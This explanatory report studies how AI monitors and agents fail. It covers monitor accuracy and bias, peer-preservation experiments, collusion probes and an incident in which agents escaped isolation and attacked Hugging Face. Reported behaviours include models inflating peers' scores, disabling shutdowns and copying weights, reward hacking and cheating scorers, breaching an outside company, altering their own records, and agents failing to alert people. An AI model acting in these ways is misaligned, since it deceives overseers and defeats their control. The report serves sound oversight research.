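| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless transcripts | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
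| All transcripts | 50,750 | 949,250 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 63 flagged transcripts is bad. Staff who read 200 flagged transcripts a week would find about three bad ones a week and take almost five years to finish. They would still miss the 200 bad transcripts that the auditor did not flag.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. An estimate needs only a sample. If staff read 2,000 of the flagged transcripts at random, they will find about 32 bad ones. Scaling up to all 50,750 flags gives about 800 bad transcripts, and dividing by the 80% detection rate gives an estimate of about 1,000 in the whole million. The sampling error would usually be within about 35% of the true number. If staff instead read 2,000 transcripts chosen at random from the whole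 million, they would expect to find two bad ones, too few for a useful estimate.

The company can't safely replace the human reading by subtracting the expected false alarms from the total number of flags. If the false-alarm rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, that method would put the number of bad transcripts at about 2,300. The sampling method avoids this problem, but it still depends on the detection rate. If agents' real misbehaviour is subtler than MALT's examples and the auditor catches only 40% of it, the estimate will be 500, half the true number.

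A company that wants to catch individual cases can raise the threshold for flagging. If that cut detection to 40% and false alarms to 0.1%, the auditor would flag about 1,400 transcripts, 400 of them correctly. Staff could read them all in seven weeks, but the auditor would miss 600 bad transcripts. METR sees significant room for improvement where a company can tolerate very few false alarms.

### Misses against false alarms

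Monitors differ both in how well they tell good behaviour from bad and in how readily they flag it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on 1,505 pairs of examples. Each pair contains one bad and one acceptable response to the same task, so a monitor can't do well just by flagging suspicious topics. The examples cover safety violations (such as insecure code), answers distorted by a misleading hint, and specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in a task), which overlaps with reward hacking.

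Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Across the 22 models, miss rates and false-alarm rates had a correlation of −0.54, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Some of the apparent difference in skill was therefore due to strictness. But strictness did not explain all of it, because some models did better than others on both measures.

Choosing the monitor with the lowest miss rate can mean finding fewer bad transcripts when staff can't read every flag. Suppose monitor X misses 10% of bad transcripts and flags 30% of harmless ones, while monitor Y misses 30% and flags 2%. On the million transcripts above, X raises about 300,600 flags, of which 900 are correct, and Y raises about 20,700, of which 700 are correct. Staff with time to read 20,700 flags would find all 700 of the bad transcripts Y flagged, but only about 62 of the 900 X flagged if they read its flags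 at random.

Changing a monitor's instructions often shifted the balance between missed violations and false alarms without improving it. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for each flag, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. Further training helped mainly with the kind of misbehaviour the monitors were trained on. After training on safety violations in code, a small Qwen model missed none of them, down from 59%, and raised few false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code.

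Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, examined how to distinguish an agent that cheats from one that honestly fails, which is particularly hard. The agent had to check orders against delivery records, and its visible score was the share of listed orders marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence, but honest mistakes could also leave the score too high. Of 60 runs, 14 contained an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures.

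| Monitor and instructions | Cheating attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad definition of cheating | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, list of two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad definition | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, list of two actions | 6 | 1 |

New instructions for the Llama model mostly replaced misses with false alarms. Gemini separated the two groups better, with an AUROC of 0.80 under the broad definition compared with Llama's 0.64, though 14 attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The difference may be because Gemini was much better at the task itself, or because it came from another developer, while the Llama monitor was the same model as the agent.

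Gemini did worse when the cheating took an unfamiliar form. In 25 scripted runs, the agent raised its score by completing orders that were not part of the task. Gemini usually described this accurately but never flagged it, even though its instructions defined cheating as anything that raised the score without real progress. The Llama monitor flagged all 25 runs when it had the full record of actions, but its explanations described things that had not happened.

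Gemini described the misconduct accurately but passed it, apparently because it failed to connect the extra orders with the higher score. A company that saw this might suspect collusion, but nothing in the experiment suggests that Gemini was covering for the agent. Kezendirane also found that a simple program with two rules caught every familiar form of cheating, with at most one false alarm in each study. Companies therefore need AI monitors mostly for misconduct that nobody has written a rule for, the kind Gemini failed to flag.

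### How models rate their own actions

In the tests described so far, the monitors judged work presented as someone else's. But a coding agent can also review its own work in the conversation where it produced it. Developers may find this attractive because it is simple and cheaper than having a model process the whole transcript again.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the review more lenient. They studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and compared three ways of asking for a rating:

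- **New conversation:** the user presents the action and asks the model to rate it.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

Self-attribution bias occurs when a model judges an action more leniently because the context presents the action as the model's own. All ten models showed this bias in at least some of the tests.

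In one test, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. Automated tests showed which ones worked. When the models rated the fixes in a new conversation, their ratings separated working from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code appeared in the previous turn and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. The chance of wrongly ranking a random pair of one working and one failing fix therefore rose from about 1% to 11%, mostly because the models gave failing code higher ratings than they did in a new conversation.

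The bias also affected judgements of safety. In one setting, hidden instructions in a software project had led models to write insecure code, and the bias made them five times as likely to approve it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the context presented the leak as its own action. Extreme swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

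Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect on its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues presented insecure code in a new conversation and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically changed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The bias was larger in Haiku 4.5. A test that relies on labels could miss the stronger effect of placing an action in the model's own part of the conversation.

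Companies often test monitors on a fixed set of stored examples, many of which other models or people wrote. These tests could also miss that a model judges its own work less well. In the coding test, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when one model's code was presented as another model's own earlier reply. A company relying on such examples would therefore expect 0.99, but the AUROC was 0.89 or 0.92 when the model reviewed code it had really written.

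In new conversations without the authorship cues, models rated their own code about as strictly as other models' code. A company can therefore avoid most of a model's leniency toward its own work by copying the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. However, Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and did not test agents that take many steps before reviewing their work.

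### Bias towards a model's own family

Earlier studies had found that some models favour their own work or that of related models even without such cues. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score one another's answers for qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy. Three trained people also scored each answer.

A judge might give its own answers high scores because they are good, or because it gives everyone high scores. To separate these explanations from bias, the researchers fitted an equation to the scores. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being judged, it is

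judge's score = a + b × human score + s + f

Here, a is the judge's general leniency, and b is how closely it follows the human scores. The term s applies only to the judge's own answers, and f only to answers from other models in its family. A positive s or f means that the judge scores those answers higher than the human scores would predict.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and one Llama model even marked its own answers down. The effects were small. Self-bias was around 0.02, with average scores mostly between 0.90 and 1, but that was about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human scores were also imperfect, as all three raters agreed only 81% of the time.

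In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a program could check instead of human scores. Models wrote code, and 12 judges predicted whether it would pass each test. For each judge, the researchers divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed work by the rate at which it wrongly passed failed work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

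Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20, even though GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97%. An accurate judge can have a high ratio because it rarely passes other models' failures. If it wrongly passed 0.5% of those and 10% of its own, the ratio would be 20. Some of GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot than a small model's, although the researchers report that favouritism remained after they controlled for task difficulty. On a second set of requirements, about following instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1.

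The three studies hold different things constant, so they measure different kinds of leniency.

| Study | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | The action | Whether the context presents it as the model's own |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | The quality, as people scored it | Which model wrote the answer |
| Pombal and colleagues | The fact that the work failed a test | Which model wrote the work |

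Neither a preference for a certain style nor a shared mistake can explain the bias in the first study, because the model rates the same action each time. Either could contribute to the favouritism in the other two studies, as they could in the earlier experiments with judges that resembled the models they graded.

Shared mistakes may also explain why Khullar and colleagues found little leniency in new conversations while Pombal and colleagues found a lot. Khullar and colleagues compared average ratings across good and bad code, while Pombal and colleagues looked only at work that had failed. A judge that wrongly passes a few of its own failures can still look impartial on average, but those failures matter more to a company than the average does.

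### What a fresh context or another family can remove

Giving the monitor a fresh context removes the cue that an action was its own, and requires little more than processing the transcript again. If the monitor is a copy of the worker model, though, it will still miss the mistakes they share.

A monitor from a different model family can avoid favouring the worker's family and repeating some of its mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Including accurate judges contributed more to the improvement than mixing families did.

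Neither change addresses collusion. A copy in a fresh context could still recognise the worker's style, or guess that a company would use the same model for both jobs. If it were inclined to help the worker, it could do so even if the conversation did not present the worker's action as the copy's own. A model from another family might also be inclined to protect the worker.

However, self-attribution bias can make an honest monitor look like a colluding one. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model's leniency towards its own actions is not decisive evidence of scheming, since models that are very unlikely to be scheming show it too. If a monitor approves misconduct by its own model, a company can show it the same transcript in a fresh context. Bias is the more likely explanation if the monitor then flags the misconduct, but honest error and collusion both remain possible if it approves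 the transcript again.

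## Experiments on whether models report or protect other AIs

Accuracy tests cannot show whether a monitor would knowingly cover for a worker, so researchers have given models a possible motive for leniency, such as a task in which an honest assessment leads to another model's shutdown. They have also watched what agents do about problems nobody asked them to look for.

### Assessments that lead to a shutdown

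In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company, on a task that would end another agent's existence if done faithfully. The researchers looked for peer-preservation, in which a model acts, without being told to, to keep another model from being shut down or deleted.

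In four of the six tasks, the model's job was to assess the peer, so these tasks resemble monitoring. The other two involved files containing the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a model.

| Task | What honest work required | What counted as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the peer's finances | Giving a C, which triggers shutdown | Giving a higher grade |
| Mark 20 of the peer's answers | Reporting a score below the shutdown threshold | Reporting a passing score |
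| Mark the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | Leaving the settings alone | Disabling the shutdown |
| Mark the answers, with or without human oversight | Shutting down the failing peer either way | Sparing it more often without oversight |
| Move or delete files (two tasks) | Letting the peer's weights go | Copying the weights to another server |

Nobody told the models to protect the peer. They learned only about their past dealings with it, for example from a stored memory of 47 rounds of games that test cooperation. The peer's trust score was 9.5 out of 10 when those dealings were good, 5.2 when they were neutral and 2.1 when they were bad. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, explains that the peer normally shared the model's name, so "Gemini Agent 1" would assess "Gemini Agent 2". This setup is close to the usual form of untrusted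 monitoring, where a copy of the worker reviews the worker's actions.

A model can also inflate a peer's mark by mistake. The researchers therefore repeated the assessments without mentioning any shutdown policy, and subtracted the rate of inflated marks in those runs from the original rate. A model that passed a failing peer in 45% of runs when told that failure meant shutdown, and in 15% when not told this, would score 30%.

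### How often models protected their peers

All eight models protected peers in at least some tests. They did so more often when the peer had a good record, but some protection continued even when the record was bad. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of runs. Gemini 3 Pro copied a trusted peer's weights in up to 97% of runs.

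Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, reports that GPT 5.2 gave misleading assessments and disabled shutdowns at moderate rates regardless of the peer's record, but never copied weights. GLM 4.7 relied most consistently on misleading assessments, according to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*.

The misleading assessments are the most worrying result for monitoring, even though the rates for other behaviours were more striking. Gemini 3 Pro wrote elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as right. The researchers had told it that nobody would monitor its notes, and those notes show that it was trying to raise the peer's score above the threshold. Someone who read only the final report could easily have mistaken the inflated marks for honest errors.

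Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly. It called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. This still obstructs the company, but staff can see it and give the job to another assessor.

The 99.7% figure comes from a task in which the assessor could change the shutdown settings. A monitor doesn't need that kind of access, so a company can prevent this behaviour by letting monitors read and flag transcripts but not change anything. It can't prevent misleading assessments in the same way, because assessing is the monitor's job.

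These tasks also differ from monitoring for sabotage. The peers had mostly done poor work, although one version used answers that stood in for harmful content. A model might spare a peer that performs poorly but still report a dangerous one.

### Whether the results show solidarity

The researchers drew some criticism for suggesting that the models might be showing "something resembling AI solidarity", though they also proposed a general aversion to harming other agents (Rogelberg, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, 2026). Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected that this treats models too much like people, and said it is sounder to see them as "just doing weird things". Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive (Axios, *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026). Dawn Song told Kahn that the team does not know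 the cause, which could also be role-playing or imitation of human writing.

The motive matters to a company because it affects when the behaviour will recur. A model that is playing a part in a story may behave differently in ordinary work. A model that avoids causing harm may give a lenient report on any worker it expects to suffer from a bad one.

The scenarios suggest a story in which the model reads about its long relationship with a partner, then discovers that its task will end that partner. The team chose games unrelated to the task so that the record of them would seem irrelevant, but a model might assume that the record was there for a reason.

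The wording of the instructions could also affect the results. Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that models almost stopped scheming against their own shutdown once prompts no longer stressed the importance of a goal. Dawn Song replied that the peer-preservation prompts contained no such emphasis. However, those prompts told models that they needed no permission and should keep working until they had nothing left to do.

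The follow-up responds to many of these objections. Some versions of its experiments remove those instructions, use real company names, use peers from other model families, or replace the games with a history of small talk about subjects such as weather and travel. One control replaces the peer's weights with a customer database, to test whether models save anything that looks valuable. In other versions, the company explicitly tells the model not to interfere. The paper's full title states that models resist other models' shutdown "in defiance of user instructions".

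The team also ran the file tasks in commercial agent software connected to real servers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the peer's weights there too. But the weights were fake, and in 16 runs agents inspected the file and found that it was almost all zeros. The team saw no major change in behaviour after this. However, the models may have suspected a test from the start.

### What a replication found

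*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on LessWrong, repeated the tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. It covered only the behaviours for which the original results were statistically significant. In most tasks, models again protected peers more when the relationship was better.

The rates were less stable. GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% figure may therefore no longer describe the model that customers use. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often, but made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often.

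The models seem to have been aware that they were acting against their instructions. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 runs with misaligned behaviour, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with the task and justified going ahead.

The most informative new test replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how much the models protected people and AI peers. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs and makes a general reluctance to cause harm a more plausible explanation. A monitor with that reluctance could still be too lenient toward other AIs.

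Dietrich proposes hiding the names of the assessed models from the model that supervises them, on the theory that recognising a peer triggers the protective behaviour, but did not test this. If models protect people about as much as they protect other AIs, hiding names may have little effect, and hiding the consequences of a bad assessment might work better.

### Judges that know the consequences

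*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a larger experiment to isolate the effect of a judge knowing the consequences of its scores. Three models judged whether 1,520 stored responses were safe. The responses stayed the same, but the judge's instructions sometimes included a sentence stating that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that had written the responses, or that high scores would lead to its use by millions of people.

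The effect was clearest on subtly harmful responses. The table gives the share of one set of 150 that each judge marked as unsafe.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39% | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33% | 26% | 31% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 33% | 33% | 31% |

Every judge became more lenient under every condition. But the threat of shutdown had the smallest effect on average, which one would not expect if the judges were trying to save the other model. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of wider use to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model would reach more people. They suggest that training may have given the judges a habit of avoiding conflict. But leniency at the prospect of wider use would also fit a wish to help the other model, so the experiment does not settle the motive.

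These shifts are much smaller than the highest rates of peer-preservation, and they occurred without any story about a trusted partner. They were also harder to detect. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements for words referring to the consequences and found none. Dawn Song recommends monitoring models' reasoning to catch peer-preservation. This could have exposed Gemini 3 Pro's plans but would have missed this bias. A simpler way for a company to avoid the problem is to leave consequences out of the monitor's instructions, though a capable monitor may guess what happens to a worker it flags.

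### Problems that fall between agents

Agents can also allow harm without trying to protect anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In the main software task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set of 100 would bring the average to at least $1,445, even with no unnecessary treatment. So the agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard.

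Each team had a manager and eight coders, and each coder was responsible for one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models do not always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

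The researchers attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did discover that it would miss sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. This resembles the shirking that Sagan feared among guards. Developers often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but here that meant no agent took responsibility for the program as a whole.

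A statistical analysis supports this explanation. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team. The gap fell to 18 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, to 17 after also adjusting for whether an agent had noticed harm, and to 4 after also adjusting for whether an agent had tried to fix the harm. The large final drop suggests that failing to act on a known problem mattered more than failing to look for one. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified these behaviours from the transcripts after being told how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgements. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

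### Why a safety lead helped more than mutual critique

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make teams as safe as single agents. The table shows how much four of these methods raised the safety score on the sepsis task, and how much of each gain came from more testing, noticing and fixing.

| Change to the team | Gain in safety score | Share of gain from testing, noticing and fixing |
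|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Specification and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The group chat let all nine agents raise concerns, although agents can learn of a problem this way without any one of them being responsible for solving it. The chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

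Mutual critique was no more dependable. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, and also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, probably because a reviewer approves or returns one coder's part, so a program can pass every review and still be unsafe as a whole.

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the entire program and had permission to change any part of it. Permission alone does not seem to have been enough, because telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible and should fix any problem they saw did not work reliably. The lead, by contrast, was the only coder with that responsibility.

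The manager wrote the safety specification before dividing up the work. The specification seems to have made each coder's own decisions more cautious, but it barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. On its own it helped modestly and inconsistently, and the lead alone had uneven results with two models. Together, they brought teams back to the single-agent range with every model on the sepsis task. They also nearly closed the gap on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where teams remained 8 points behind.

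A third set of tasks involved writing consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead made them more ethical than the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller even without an ethics lead.

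Companies that rely on agents to check each other's work could adopt these measures cheaply, but the measures address neglect, not collusion or shared mistakes. A safety lead that runs on the same model as the rest of the team would have the same blind spots, and if the model were inclined to cover for its copies, the lead would have more power to do so.

### Whether agents tell their users

Agents may also come across signs of wrongdoing by an AI outside their own team. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether they tell their users. An assistant had to look up a fact, such as the status of a reservation, on a simulated message board. The page also contained a message from one AI to another. Some messages were harmless, while others asked the recipient to do something like cancel the reservation and hide the cancellation.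 Half of the messages were in plain text and half in a simple cipher.

In half of the sessions, the user added one sentence asking to be told about any messages addressed to other AI agents. The table shows how many of 128 sessions, split equally among four models, produced a report that mentioned another AI as the recipient.

| Message | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain text | 16 | 127 |
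| Harmless, plain text | 2 | 116 |
| Harmful, encoded | 0 | 70 |
| Harmless, encoded | 2 | 70 |

Models therefore rarely volunteered the information but nearly always gave it when asked, if they could read the message. Including looser warnings that did not mention an AI recipient, models warned users without being asked about 36 of the 128 harmful plain-text messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 29 of those warnings in its 32 sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave none.

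For the harmful encoded messages, the request raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reports from 0 to 32 out of 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0 to 26. Qwen 3.5 reached only 8. Claude reached 4, but only 4 of its 32 sessions finished, and a filter on the service blocked most of the others. The average for encoded messages is therefore weak evidence of how willing Claude was to report.

Agents that stayed silent were usually not covering for another AI. Some never decoded the message, and the request may have worked partly by making agents look more closely. But Guey and colleagues verified 11 plain-text cases in which an agent understood the message and still did not tell the user. Agents rarely obeyed the harmful messages, with 6 harmful outcomes in 512 sessions. An assistant could therefore do its job correctly and still leave its user unaware that someone was trying to interfere.

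A monitor already has instructions to report, so it is more like the agents that received the request. The result matters more for ordinary workers, which might see misconduct that no monitor sees. A standing instruction to report it would be easy to add. Guey and colleagues also cite an experiment, *The Sentinel's Dilemma*, in which an agent told to spy on others found and reported covert coordination among them. But in the message-board test, the assistant had no history with the other AIs and reporting did them no visible harm, so the high reporting rates may not hold when a report would lead to a peer's shutdown.

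### Detecting collusion inside the models

A monitor that reads only agents' messages may miss collusion if the agents keep those messages innocuous. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes how researchers at Oxford's Witt Lab examined the models' internal activity instead. They trained probes to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones, then combined the signals from all the agents in a group. A group might look suspicious, for instance, if the internal activity of a few members differed from that of the rest.

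The scenarios included committee votes, sabotaged code reviews and stock-market manipulation. An ordinary monitor had the most difficulty with a game of blackjack in which one agent secretly passed information to a teammate through apparent table talk. The researchers tested models from four open-weight families, and for each family the best method separated colluding games from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, even though the probes had learned from a very different kind of interaction.

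A monitor that read only the conversation could not reliably tell which games were honest. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, including the honest ones. The probes were less reliable in the other scenarios, which are closer to what a company would want to monitor.

If collusion is rare, most of the runs flagged by even a very accurate probe will be honest. But the probes take little compute, so a company could use them to choose which transcripts people read first.

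The probes must also be trained on examples of collusion, which so far come from staged scenarios. A monitor that silently approves a copy's work may not exchange any hidden signals, so its internal activity could look quite different from that of a model tipping off a teammate in a card game. Nobody yet has a collection of real cases to check this.

Finally, the method requires access to the models' internal activity, which a company normally cannot see in a rival's closed model. Using such a model as the monitor may reduce the risk that it shares a goal with the model it monitors, but it also rules out this check for collusion.

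## What incidents and working monitoring systems show

In the peer-preservation tests, researchers wrote the story that gave a model its reason to protect another, but in July 2026 hundreds of agents at OpenAI cooperated without anyone having staged it. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

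The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records.

### How the agents cooperated

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

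Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as specified. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. The attack was unnecessary even for this purpose, because they had already worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted. They wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained them.

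METR's AI analysts classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Most agents had several, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

| Apparent motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
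| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Copies with separate scores can have opposed interests, but these agents shared an interest in finding a general way to cheat, which would have helped them all. They had little need for the kind of bargain Yudkowsky describes, and METR found very few explicit trades. A monitor that scored points for reporting misconduct would have different incentives, so the incident is better evidence about collusion among workers than between a worker and its monitor.

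Some agents acted against their own interests by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose. Other agents pressured those who were reluctant. At least one agent backed out after deciding that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the group.

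METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because sender and reader were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This fits the argument that copies of a model need less communication to coordinate than different models do.

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, and believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. That explanation doesn't require AIs to have any special loyalty to one another. But if it is right, a monitor built from the same model may have picked up the habit too.

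### Refusing to take part and telling people

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Those agents were already cooperating without authorisation, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents in general would do.

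METR describes one agent that decided the activity was malicious and did not take part. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away" and reports that some acted to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent asked the group whether it could email a real person to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after a second agent objected on ethical grounds. METR thinks the objector probably took part in the attack, however.

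Other agents could also pressure an agent into dropping its objections. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. A monitor could face similar pressure, since it has to read whatever the worker writes.

No agent alerted a person. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the other agents, as if the group were a suitable authority.

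Nobody had asked these agents to report one another, and asking made a large difference in the experiment by Guey and colleagues. The agents' silence shows that a company cannot count on working agents to volunteer information, but it is much weaker evidence about how an agent assigned to monitor others would behave.

### Warnings that did not stop the agents

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

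- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and noticed that agents had reached the internet against the rules.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were passing messages, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and resumed the evaluations on July 7, while the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages.
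- The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

The June alert was correct and reached people two weeks before the break-in, but did not prevent it. A second monitor flagging the same activity might have made no difference. A monitor that explained what the agents were trying to do could have been more useful. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations.

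OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But during its investigation OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour, so detecting this incident does not show how well it would detect something new. To prevent the break-in, staff would also have had to respond more forcefully than they did in June.

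Other safeguards might have prevented much of the behaviour a monitor would have had to catch. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers.

### Investigating GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's investigation was a case of untrusted monitoring. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. In the larger of two overlapping sets, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was analysing transcripts from other copies of itself. The other 1,074 came from the internal research model, which METR could not use for the analysis because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

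The analysts, which often managed large groups of sub-agents, wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples of this work, but found both the transcripts and the analyses hard to interpret. In practice they had to defer to the analysts to a substantial extent. METR reports several errors:

- One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not realise for some time.
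- Another invented differences between two sets of data.
- A search for deception failed to notice that agents had altered parts of their own records. A later, more specific search found this in 96 transcripts but still missed several cases.
- The search for agents that considered alerting people returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.

Some of the counts also depended heavily on definitions. The final search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering their records, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%.

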